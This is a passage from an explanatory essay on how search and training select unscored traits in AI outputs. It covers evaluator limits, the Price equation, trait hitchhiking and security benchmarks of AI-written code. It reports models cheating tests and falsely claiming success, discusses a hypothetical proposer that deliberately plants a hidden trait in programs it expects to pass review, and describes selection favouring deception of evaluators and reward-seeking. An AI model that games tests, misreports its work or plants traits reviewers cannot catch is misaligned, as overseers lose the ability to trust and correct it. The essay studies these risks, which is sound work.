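| One day by a top researcher | 2²⁵⁰ | 1 in 2¹⁵⁰ |
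| One month | 2²⁰⁰ | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ |
| Five years | 2¹⁵⁰ | 1 in 2⁵⁰ |

Even after five years, the correct share is about one in a million billion. These numbers are guesses made to illustrate an argument, and nobody has measured them. Wentworth gave a more general version of the argument that doesn't need numbers. Among all ten-page documents, those that look good and are also good have to satisfy a second complicated condition, and each such condition shrinks the number of documents exponentially.

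Christiano pointed out that this would also apply to human authors, implying that almost everything people write to look like good alignment work is persuasive and wrong. He considered that only partly true. He also distrusted an argument whose conclusion doesn't change with the evaluator's ability until the evaluator is nearly perfect. Wentworth accepted that this was a crux of their disagreement. He thought that people who write a proposal know how they arrived at it and can trust that process, whereas an AI's real reasoning may be so unlike ours that it would find it easier to fake a process people can follow.

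The share of good candidates in the accepted set is a bad estimate of the chance that the next accepted candidate is good, because nobody draws candidates from that set at random. Suppose an evaluator accepts any sorting program that passes 1,000 varied tests. A correct program becomes faulty, but still passes, if someone adds a line that returns a wrong answer for one untested list. There are about 2³²⁰ lists of ten 32-bit numbers, so each correct program has about that many faulty variants that pass, and nearly the whole accepted set is faulty. But programmers and language models don't write lines like that without a reason, and most of the programs they write that pass the tests do sort lists correctly.

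This weakens the counting argument and supports the view that the proposer decides. The participant who counted the strings similarly said that truth-seeking researchers only ever reach a tiny part of the 2²⁰⁰ persuasive ideas, and that most of the ideas they reach are true. If so, their proposals are reliable largely because of how they produce them.

Christiano agreed that fooling people is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. His main reply was that he expected good work to quickly become easier as evaluations get longer and include well-informed critics who look for flaws, though this depends on the kind of work. Suppose an AI needs ten days to write a sound proposal, one day to write a misleading one that survives an hour of review, and thirty days to write a misleading one that survives a year of expert criticism. If it optimized only for approval, it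 would write a misleading proposal when the review is short and a sound one when the review is long, even if misleading proposals vastly outnumber sound ones.

Relying on this for every proposer would be a mistake. An AI with a goal of its own might be willing to spend the thirty days, and in some subjects there may be no practical review that makes deception take more effort than honesty. A participant who doubted that people are good judges of informal arguments cited AES, a widely used encryption standard. He roughly guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning which attacks a good cipher has to resist, and still nobody has proved that it is secure. Christiano maintained that recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one, which may be right even if both are very hard.

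Leike conceded part of the objection. He expected that people would eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI proposals from ones that only look good, and he thought it unlikely that they could reliably avoid accepting bad ones without help. He worried less about people rejecting good ones, since an AI can always produce more. His hope rested on a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance can evaluate proposals better than they can generate them.

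Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. His best guess there is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, and that many of their other disagreements follow from this. In the 2022 exchange, however, Christiano defended a more modest claim. He accepted that recognition is not trivial, but not that it is as hard as generation.

### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

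Pfau and Irving also co-wrote a recent version of the argument that doesn't need a hostile proposer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sets aside AI systems that secretly pursue an objective of their own. It focuses on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge in a systematically flawed way. One example is deciding how much a set of experiments reveals about the safety of a future AI. Identifying a bus in a picture is also fuzzy, but it is easy to judge.

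The problem comes from selecting work by whether reviewers approve it. Say an AI's research contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. The work that passes still contains 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones. If the owner then trains the AI on the reviewers' verdicts, it learns to avoid the errors they catch but is under little or no pressure to avoid the others. The errors that remain therefore depend on which ones the AI makes and which of those the reviewers miss.

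Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why this could be worse for AI research than for human research. AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. They may also use arguments that no person can follow. And many copies of one model are likely to share mistakes. If five independent studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If all five depend on the same faulty assumption, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10. A reviewer who treated them as independent would then be far too confident.

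Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests from earlier in 2026 as evidence that models make such errors. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models will produce work that only looks finished, but they are weaker evidence that reviewers would miss it, because the developers caught these cases. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

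In most sciences, later experiments expose errors that reviewers missed. Physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and then special relativity led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't depend on this kind of correction, because researchers may not discover that a safety assessment was wrong until a dangerous AI has been released.

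## The view that unscored properties shift without anyone intending it

The errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe accumulate although neither the owner nor the AI wants them. On the third view, any unscored property can similarly become more common during a search, without anyone wanting or noticing it, if it tends to occur together with something that raises the score.

Breeding animals for one trait can unintentionally change others. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) cite Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist who began breeding silver foxes in 1959 and selected them only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

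### Selection for a property and selection of things that have it

The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced a distinction for such cases in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection* and illustrated it with a child's toy. *From Toys to Games*, a paper about the comparison between natural selection and a filter, describes the toy as a stack of platforms whose holes get smaller towards the bottom, with balls of different sizes and colours inside. When someone shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, every ball at the bottom will be green, but they got there because of their size.

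Sober (2008) restates the two definitions in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*. There is selection *for* a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. There is selection *of* a trait if individuals with it do better on average, whatever the reason. In the toy example, there is selection of both small balls and green balls, but selection for smallness only.

Two traits often go together because they have a common cause. *The causal pie model*, a paper on causes in evolution and ecology, gives the example of mice whose predators overlook the small ones. If the gene that makes mice small also makes their eyes green, green eyes will spread even though they don't help mice survive. The sorting search could produce the same pattern. Suppose leaving out a check for missing entries makes programs faster but also makes them silently drop those entries. Ranking by speed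 will then favor programs that drop missing entries, even though dropping them gains nothing on tests that don't contain any.

Sober was replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that selection for a trait requires either an agent who chooses on purpose or general laws about which traits raise fitness, and that evolution has neither. Sober answered that claims about what was selected for are claims about causes, and causes don't depend on anyone's purposes. Fodor himself accepted that a filter with round holes sorts marbles by shape even if all the round ones are red, because a green round marble would have gone through too.

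Biologists can rarely run that experiment on a whole population, but the owner of an evaluator can change one property of a program and score it again. If someone rewrites Program B to make a second copy of the list and its score stays the same, the score doesn't select for either way of using memory.

### The Price equation

Selection of a trait is enough to determine how common it becomes, even if nobody knows what caused the selection. George Price published an equation for this in 1970. Applied to a search, it says

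ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the amount of the trait in one candidate. For a trait that is either present or absent, s is 1 or 0.
- T is the average of s over all candidates, and ΔT is its change from one batch to the next.
- ω is a candidate's weight, meaning its share of the population after selection divided by its share before. The average weight is 1.
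- Cov(ω, s) is the covariance, which is the average of ω × s minus the average of ω times the average of s. It is positive if candidates with the trait tend to get higher weights.
- Δs is the difference in the trait between a candidate and its successors in the next batch, and E is an average over the candidates before selection.

The equation follows from subtracting the old average, E[s], from the new average, E[ω(s + Δs)], because ω averages 1. Its first term measures selection. The second, called transmission, measures how the trait changes as it passes from a candidate to its successors.

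Suppose 30% of candidates have some unscored trait U, half of all candidates pass, and 45% of those that pass have U. Of 1,000 candidates, 300 would have U and 500 would pass, including 225 with U.

| | Have U | Lack U | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 225 | 275 | 500 |
| Fail | 75 | 425 | 500 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Each passing candidate goes from being one of 1,000 candidates to one of 500, so its weight is 2. A failing candidate has a weight of 0. The average of ω × s is 2 × 0.225 = 0.45. Subtracting the product of the averages, 1 × 0.30, gives a covariance of 0.15, which equals the rise from 30% to 45%.

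If the system keeps the accepted programs unchanged, the transmission term is zero. If a model rewrites them all and removes U from one in five of the programs that have it, the term is −0.2 × 0.45 = −0.09, and 36% of programs in the next batch have U.

If U is unrelated to the score, the covariance is zero, and U is as common among accepted candidates as among all the candidates the proposer generates. If a model leaves a security hole in 30% of its programs, then on average 30% of the programs that pass tests unrelated to security will have one too. In this case, the proposer's tendencies determine how common U is among accepted candidates, as in the second view.

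But this only holds on average, and a search that keeps few candidates can be far from the average. When FunSearch clears a weak subpopulation, it reseeds it with a single program, and all later programs there descend from that one. U may become universal in the subpopulation or disappear from it, depending on whether that program happens to have U.

It also follows that selection can't create a trait that no candidate has. If s is 0 for every candidate, the covariance is 0 too, however much the evaluator would favour the trait. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the corresponding point about training, that the reward applies only to what the model tries out.

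### Traits that spread during training

Soubki and colleagues apply the Price equation to reinforcement learning, in which a model answers prompts, a reward function scores the answers, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. They call a trait a hitchhiker if training makes it more or less common even though the reward does not explicitly target it.

Their first experiment uses a table of 512 prompts, with 16 possible actions each, instead of a language model. Each prompt-action pair has a random quality, which alone determines how likely it is to earn a reward, and a trait that is either present or absent. The researchers can make the trait more common among good actions or among bad ones. Training starts with all 16 actions equally likely and runs for 2,000 updates.

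The trait had no effect on the reward, and the reward function was the same each time. Through correlation alone, the trait spread when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was more common among bad ones. This result is more informative than the close match between the trait's course and the running total from the Price equation. That match is weak evidence because the equation follows from its definitions and has to balance.

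The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint. In one, the model had to calculate (36 + 22) × 6 and choose from 356, 344, 359 and 348. The hint was that another person had suggested 348, which is correct. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. The researchers varied how often the training hints were correct, from 10% to 90%, and also trained a model without hints. Every run had 100 updates, each with 16 new questions and eight answers per question.

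They then measured how easily a wrong hint could sway the model. They gave it a fixed set of 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints, and checked how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer.

| Training hints that were correct | Effect of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|
| No hints, 10% or 25% | Close to zero |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | The model followed almost all of them |

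A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic does better by following a hint that is right half the time. The researchers calculated the Price estimates from samples of the model's answers, and these estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

This is a less pure case of hitchhiking than the table. Following a hint that is usually better than a guess produces more correct answers, so in Sober's terms training selected for it. But following a hint also lost reward whenever the hint was wrong. If half the hints are wrong, a model that follows every hint gets only half the questions right, whereas one that had learned the arithmetic could get them all right. The second model would have scored higher, but training could only reinforce answers that the model in the experiment actually gave. The experiment is therefore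 good evidence that training with a correct reward can produce a bad habit, but weaker evidence about properties that don't affect the score.

In a third experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, while it trained on arithmetic word problems. Features are patterns of internal activity that a separate program identifies. Those associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, those associated with wrong answers became less active, and those unrelated to correctness stayed near their original level overall. Most of the change happened in the first five of the 20 updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

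The correlation at the start therefore indicated the direction of the change but not its size. Soubki and colleagues say the equation accounts for changes that have already happened, and that forecasting would need further assumptions about how the model and its traits evolve. They recommend measuring unwanted traits throughout training as well as at the end. They also suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward, which requires someone to have identified the trait first.

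### Filtering a fixed proposer and training one

Training has a lasting effect that filtering lacks, because it changes the model that writes the next batch. Suppose that in every batch, as in the example, 75% of the candidates with U pass and 39% of the others do. Filtering alone raises the share of U from 30% to 45% within each batch, but the next batch starts at 30% again. If training made the model reproduce the mix of accepted candidates exactly, each new batch would start with the share of U found among the last batch's accepted candidates.

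| Batch | Fixed model: offered with U | Fixed model: accepted with U | Trained model: offered with U | Trained model: accepted with U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% | 30% | 45% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% | 45% | 61% |
| 3 | 30% | 45% | 61% | 75% |
| 4 | 30% | 45% | 75% | 85% |
| 5 | 30% | 45% | 85% | 92% |

The starting rate makes a large difference. With the same advantage, a trait that begins at 1% gains less than one percentage point in the first batch and needs eight rounds of selection to exceed half. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies how the traits a model has before reinforcement learning affect the outcome, and describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A training run that ends early may therefore greatly amplify common traits but barely affect rare ones, even if both are equally useful.

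A trained model also carries its traits to other tasks. The arithmetic model followed wrong hints on a separate set of questions, and a customer who used it for something else might find the same habit there. If a developer trains a second model on the accepted candidates, that model may also pick up traits that the filter didn't check.

Selection can continue once a model is in use. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that a customer may give the next job to the AI instance that completed the last one, and a platform may cut off an instance that breaks a rule. It also describes test environments where an automated scorer checks only task completion. An instance that finished the job by annoying everyone involved would score as well as a polite one.

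FunSearch falls between filtering and training. Its language model never changes, but it includes accepted programs in later prompts, and the model tends to imitate them. A program that stores its data in an unusual way may therefore have many successors that do the same, if the score doesn't favor changing it.

Rewriting can also add or remove a trait regardless of the score. Suppose the model adds U to 5% of the programs that lack it and removes it from 20% of those that have it. If selection doesn't affect U, the share of programs with U settles at 5/(5 + 20), or 20%, whether all or none of the first programs had it. OpenEvolve's default suggestion to simplify long programs acts through the same term of the equation, since it makes the successors shorter even if length has no effect on the score.

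Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, makes a similar distinction between the two terms. He models AI systems that design their successors while people decide how much computing power each one receives. This allocation acts as fitness, but people can't control which successors a system suggests. In one simple case, every system suggests a single successor that is worse than itself. Fitness then falls in every generation, and people can't prevent this by choosing because they never have two options.

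Harris also shows that a system's long-term success depends on how good its descendants are as well as on its own fitness. The same can be true in a search over programs. Suppose Programs A and B have equal scores and the system rewrites them equally often, but A is readable and B is obscure, so the model produces a working program from A 80% of the time and from B only 40% of the time. If their descendants are like them, A's will outnumber B's by 2 to 1 after one round and by 32 to 1 after five.

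A search can select for a property over several rounds even if no round scores it. No evaluator measured readability here, so making A harder to read would not have changed its score. But A had more surviving descendants because it was readable, so the search selected for readability over several rounds.

### Why some habits spread more than others

Reinforcement learning often uses many kinds of task at once, and a trait that helps in some may hurt in others. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a "behavioral selection model" for predicting which patterns of thought training will produce. A pattern spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected, though the outcome also depends on how likely the AI was to have the pattern to begin with. Redwood's model covers motivations as modest as closing every open bracket, so a pattern can spread this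 way without the AI having any long-term goal.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, gives a more mathematical treatment. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the method on several training set-ups and models. One aim is to let researchers find and remove the pressure that produces a harmful trait.

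The framework predicts that for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. For example, if 10,000 practice attempts are split evenly across 10 kinds of task, a skill that helps with only one kind gets 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds, it gets 10. A habit that helps with every task can gain from all 10,000 in both cases.

Reasoning carefully is such a habit, and so is working out what the grader rewards and aiming for that. An evaluator that checks only final answers gives both habits the same credit when they lead to the same answer. Developers often add variety so that a model will learn general skills, but on this account that variety could also teach the model to seek reward.

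### Correlations that a proposer creates

The covariance in the Price equation can have any cause. In the cases so far, the trait and the score were correlated because of a common cause, because the trait helped to earn the reward, or by chance. A proposer with a goal could also cause the correlation.

Suppose the AI can predict which 500 of its 1,000 programs will pass, and puts U into 300 of those and none of the others. U still appears in 30% of the proposed programs, but now in 60% of the accepted ones, and the covariance is 0.30 instead of 0.15. Blind mutation can't do this because it occurs without information about which programs will pass. The agents in AgenticEvolve might be able to, since they test their ideas before submitting anything.

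Harris's model leaves this possibility out. He assumes that AI systems don't adapt their designs to the behaviour of other systems or people, and he considers it unhelpful in this context to ascribe intentions to them. He does show that if deceiving human evaluators raises a system's fitness beyond what its real ability would give it, evolution will favour both ability and deception. He recommends replacing human judgment with objective criteria to make it harder to benefit from deceiving people. But a proposer that adds U only to programs that really pass an objective test isn't misrepresenting their performance on it.

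Editing a program and scoring it again wouldn't expose such a proposer either. If removing U leaves the score unchanged, that shows only that U didn't cause the good score, which is also true of green eyes in mice. Scoring memory use instead of speed would be more informative. If U accompanied speed by accident, its advantage would probably shrink or disappear, whereas a proposer that wanted U accepted would start putting it into the programs that use the least memory. The owner can make this comparison only for a trait they can recognise, and a trait that helps under both scores would look much like a deliberate one.

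## How much candidates that pass the same tests differ, and whether the proposer explains it

An unwanted trait can appear in a program that scores well only if the evaluator doesn't rule it out, whether the proposer put it there or it spread by accident. Computer security is a good field for measuring how much an evaluator leaves unconstrained, because researchers can test separately whether a program works and whether an attack on it succeeds. If an owner's evaluator tests only whether the program works, it doesn't score security.

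### Working programs that fail security tests

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from 150 real vulnerabilities in software projects. For each one, they made three tasks by removing a function, a whole file, or a larger part of the project, and had AI coding agents write the missing code. The 450 tasks cover seven programming languages. The instructions describe what the code should do but never mention security. Two test suites hidden from the agents grade the result. One checks that the program works, and the other tries to exploit the original vulnerability.

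| Model | Programs that work | Programs that work and resist the attack | Share of working programs that are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91% | 25% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 25% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89% | 22% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% | 21% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74% | 18% | 76% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 16% | 82% |

About three-quarters of the working programs were vulnerable. This rate doesn't carry over to ordinary code, because Wu and colleagues chose features that human programmers had already got wrong, and favoured vulnerabilities with long fixes in large projects. However, each security suite tests for one known vulnerability, so a program that passes may still have others.

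In one task, the program has to run a system command that attaches a disk, using a path that a user has saved. It can pass the command and the path to the operating system as separate items, or join them into one line of text for the system's command interpreter. If it joins them, a user can save a path that contains a semicolon and a second command, and the server will run that command too. Four of the six models kept the items separate, while Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined them, and all six programs passed the same functional tests. This small choice is a free parameter, like memory use in the sorting example, but it determines whether a stranger can take over the server.

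Smaller tasks produce a lower rate of working but vulnerable programs. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models on 119 tasks that each ask for a single function, with 100 answers per task from every model. Of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94% worked and 28% worked but failed the security test, so about 30% of its working functions were vulnerable. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result among the newest flagship models, with only 13% of all its answers working but failing the security test. On the 450 larger tasks, 64% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs worked but were vulnerable, so how much working programs can differ in security depends heavily on what the owner asks for.

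An earlier result, first published in December 2025, was close to the figures for the larger tasks. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to add 186 features to Python projects. The agent framework SWE-agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the features, and 79.3% of that working code was insecure. In one case, the agent wrote a password check for the web framework Django that returns immediately if an account has no usable password, so an attacker can time the replies to find out which accounts exist. A secure version does extra work before returning so that every reply takes about the same time. The agent's function always gives the right answer, so an ordinary test would not detect the flaw.

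The 79.3% and the newer figures come from different tasks, so they don't show that models have stopped improving. When Santos de Moura and colleagues gave the same tasks to successive models from seven families, the newest flagship in every family produced more code that was both working and secure than the first.

### Programs that pass every public test

In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs that handle internet traffic are reasonably safe once they pass all the tests available during development. They ran 15 models inside the same coding agent, gave them public tests and up to three rounds of repairs, and then attacked the finished programs.

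The worst case came from Kimi-2.6, which wrote three programs to reassemble data that arrives in fragments. All three passed every public test, yet 22 of the 25 attacks with a clear outcome succeeded. The programs sorted the fragments and joined them without checking for overlaps, although the instructions listed a rule about overlaps. After the researchers gave the model a full security specification, 2 of 27 attacks succeeded. Even without that specification, no attack succeeded against the median model's reassembly programs, so this case is evidence that the public tests can pass vulnerable programs, not that most models write them.

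Li and colleagues also report that feedback from tests sometimes made code less secure. Their example is a set of programs for forwarding web requests, written by MiniMax-2.5. When the model wrote them without tests, 25% of attacks succeeded, compared with 42% when it could run tests and make repairs. They suggest that repairs aimed at the tests introduced a new weakness. That could happen, but each condition had only three programs, each facing four attacks, so the increase from three successful attacks to five may well be chance.

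Their most useful result concerns a defence for DNS resolvers, the programs that look up the internet address for a name such as example.com. An attacker may try to send a resolver a forged reply. To make this harder, the resolver can randomly mix capital and small letters in its question and reject any reply that doesn't repeat the same mixture. When the researchers asked 14 models which security checks a resolver needs, 13 mentioned this one. The same models then wrote 42 resolvers from a specification that didn't require it, and all 42 lacked it. Adding a paragraph that required the check cut the attack's successes from 42 out of 42 resolvers to 13 out of 38.

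All 42 resolvers left out the check, although the functional tests did not require them to. A reference resolver that included the check passed those tests too. The models shared a tendency to omit the check when the specification omitted it. An owner who compared several proposers and found that they all agreed could easily conclude, wrongly, that the evaluator had determined the property.

### How much of the difference follows the model

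The variation that does exist can come from differences between models or from differences among the programs that one model writes. Let s be 1 if a candidate has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let m be the model that wrote it. Then

Var(s) = Var(E[s | m]) + E[Var(s | m)]

The first term on the right is the variance between the models' average rates, and the second is the average variance within a model. Suppose two models write the same number of programs, and 90% of one model's programs have the trait but only 10% of the other's do. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.16, or 64%, lies between the models. If both models had a rate of 50%, the total would still be 0.25, but none of it would lie between them, and knowing which model wrote a program would not help the owner predict whether it has the trait.

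The counts that Wu and colleagues published allow a similar calculation for security. Six models tried 450 tasks once each, for a total of 2,700 attempts. Differences between the models' overall rates account for only 0.6% of the variation in whether an attempt was both working and secure. Differences between tasks account for 56%, though part of that is chance, because each task had only six attempts. The remaining 44% combines chance with cases where a particular model is unusually good or bad at a particular task. These can't be separated because each model tried each task only once. For example, we can't tell whether Kimi-K3 always joins a disk command into one line of text or does so half the time.

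The tasks matter so much because models are much better at some kinds of protection than others. Of the families of weaknesses in the benchmark, models most often avoided memory errors, with 34% of attempts both working and secure. Preventing these errors usually takes a check within the code being written, such as whether a list is empty. Models almost never prevented programs from disclosing information they shouldn't, with a rate below 1%. That protection depends on a policy that the instructions don't state. In a related case, a task asked for a function that fetches whatever is stored at an address, including an address on the server's own disk. No model restricted the function to the intended folder, so a user could retrieve the server's list of accounts.

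Santos de Moura and colleagues have 100 answers per task, so they can say more about individual models. Some of the weaknesses they tested show very different patterns.

| Weakness | How often working code had it | What the difference follows |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a user's text into a log without removing line breaks | Close to always, in every model family and language | Nothing, since nearly all models leave out the step |
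| Putting a user's text into a web page without making it safe | Never for the newest OpenAI flagship, always for the Qwen models | The model |
| Accepting a login token without fixing which signature method it must use | 73% in Go, 4% in Python | The programming language's library |
| Loading a settings file in a way that can run code hidden in it | 80% in Python, 0% in JavaScript | The loading function that the prompt or library offers |

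The row about web pages is the best evidence here that a proposer can determine an unscored property. The last two rows are evidence of a different influence, because they show large gaps even with all the models pooled. The usual Python library requires the programmer to name a signature method before it reads a login token, so nearly every model names one. Several of these weaknesses were measured on only one or two tasks, and the exact percentages would probably change with different tasks.

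The same study also shows that replacing one model with another can reduce security even when the evaluator stays the same. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses that the researchers examined closely. An owner who upgraded and reran only the functional tests would not detect this decline.

Zhao and colleagues compared models on tasks that all of them had solved. The share of solutions that were secure ranged from 18% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had solved the fewest tasks overall. Models that are better at passing the tests don't seem to write more secure code. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 of the 186 tasks in any framework, so each percentage is based on few programs. The secure share also varied when the same model was used in different agent frameworks, from 17% to 23%.

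### The code that a model reads first

A coding agent reads parts of a project before it adds to it. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, measured what happens when that existing code is insecure. They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred, removed the code there, and asked agents to write it again. The agents got the same instructions for two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere included the relevant safety check and one where it didn't.

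GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the error in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure, and in 42% when it wasn't. The average drop across five models was 35 percentage points, and the smallest was 25. On the 271 tasks that all six models completed in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the most and least secure models were 10 points apart. The tasks are different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the code a model is shown can affect the security of its output more than the choice of model does.

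One limitation is that a program only had to compile and survive a known attack to count as a success, and no functional tests checked the rest of its behaviour. In a second experiment, with functional tests, the agents wrote new web applications next to finished, unrelated ones. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of programs that were both working and secure, and secure ones raised it, with an average gap of 8 points between the two. This gap is much smaller than in the first experiment, but the agents had no need to read the neighbouring applications.

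An insecure pattern could spread in the same way in a search loop such as FunSearch's, which includes earlier programs in later prompts.

### Program length under the same evaluators

Length matters less than security, but it's easier to measure and shows a model's style clearly. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied three search systems, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, to ten problems in computer systems research, such as scheduling jobs on cheap cloud machines that may shut down at any time. Each system ran three times per problem with GPT-5 and three times with Gemini 3 Pro, for up to 100 rounds.

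Programs from GPT-5 averaged 461 lines and those from Gemini 3 Pro 289. GPT-5's were longer on all ten problems. On the job-scheduling problem, GPT-5 averaged 378 lines and Gemini 163, but on one about network congestion the averages were 415 and 387. Cheng and colleagues describe GPT-5's code as modular, with a lot of handling for unusual cases, and Gemini's as minimal.

Part of this difference could be useful, since longer programs sometimes combined more techniques and scored better. A fairer test of a free parameter would compare programs with nearly equal scores. The problem of placing AI models on graphics processors comes close, because all combinations of system and model scored within half a percent of each other.

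| Search system | Average score with GPT-5 | Average score with Gemini 3 Pro | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 26.23 | 26.24 | 73 lines |
| GEPA | 26.19 | 26.16 | 314 lines |
| ShinkaEvolve | 26.26 | 26.25 | 385 lines |

The longest programs are five times as long as the shortest and score practically the same. The search system explains more of this difference in length than the model does, since the two models averaged 328 and 186 lines on this problem. OpenEvolve's default suggestion to simplify long programs may be one reason, as may its bias toward small edits over complete rewrites. So "the proposer" has to include the model's prompts and editing rules as well as the model. An owner who blames GPT-5 for a long program might get a shorter one by changing only the search system.

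Longer programs can also have other properties that the evaluator doesn't score. On the network problem, GPT-5's longer programs under ShinkaEvolve contained memory errors that Gemini's shorter ones did not.

### Training methods found by automated researchers

The candidates in a search can also be methods for training an AI. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a search for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. The ten kinds of behaviour included deception and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's false belief. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them. Each method had about half an hour on one processor, and a search could last 48 hours.

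The evaluator scores a trained model on three to five benchmarks for the behaviour in question. For each benchmark b it computes how much of the distance to a perfect score the training has covered:

c_b = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has covered half the distance to 1.0, so c_b is 0.5. The total is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a low fraction on any one benchmark lowers it sharply. For example, fractions of 0.5 and 0.02 on two benchmarks have a geometric mean of 0.1, whereas their ordinary average is 0.26.

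The searches' top-scoring methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts.

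The score leaves out much of what training may change. A method for reducing sycophancy is scored on sycophancy benchmarks, so it could make a model more deceptive without losing points. A separate check disqualifies methods that damage general ability, but it covers only school mathematics, following instructions and exam questions on many subjects. It doesn't test whether the model can still write programs or keep track of a long conversation.

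The check also uses a threshold, rejecting a method only if the entire margin of error around the trained model's score is below the original model's score. On a 500-question test, a model that scores about 60% has a margin of roughly 4 points either way, so a method could lower a model's score by about 4 points and still pass without penalty.

Chen and colleagues measured some unscored behaviour afterwards by putting the trained models through open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods still helped in almost every case. However, when the agents worked with only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. This is good evidence that a broader score can constrain properties it doesn't measure directly, at least if they're closely related to the ones it does. It's much weaker evidence about unrelated properties, such as programming ability.

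The agents also didn't settle on a single kind of method. The researchers sorted every proposal into families and found that variety fell only slightly as scores rose. All the agents ran on the same model, so the main experiments can't show whether another proposer would have favoured other methods. Chen and colleagues did vary the starting point, and the 30 searches that began with a human idea reached similar scores to the 30 that didn't. Two methods with the same score could still leave a model with different habits, which comparing scores can't reveal.

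### Telling a tendency from a goal

Nearly all of this evidence is about tendencies. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues examined 20 failed attempts by each model and found patterns in how the models failed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including its vulnerability. GLM-5.3 tended to allow an action when the instructions were unclear, and Kimi-K3 omitted anything the instructions didn't state explicitly. A model can have any of these habits without aiming to make the program insecure.

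Models often leave flaws in code that they can recognize, and the simplest explanation is that they concentrate on what the instructions mention and don't apply everything they know. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code that they had just written, the agents identified the flaw 70% of the time. A person who knowingly left a flaw might well have a motive. But the models also knew about the check missing from the DNS resolvers, and most of them added it at least some of the time once the specification required it. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that were both working and secure rose from 25% to 46%.

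This doesn't rule out a goal, since a model that wanted to leave holes might also stop when someone asked about security, to avoid discovery. A better test could start by running several proposers under one evaluator. Researchers would give each model the same tasks and prompts, collect perhaps 100 passing programs per task from each, and compare the variation within and between models. The data from Santos de Moura and colleagues already have nearly this form. But a large difference between models would only show that the proposer matters, not that it has a goal. For example, GPT-5 writes longer programs than Gemini 3 Pro on every problem, but this doesn't have to be because it wants long programs.

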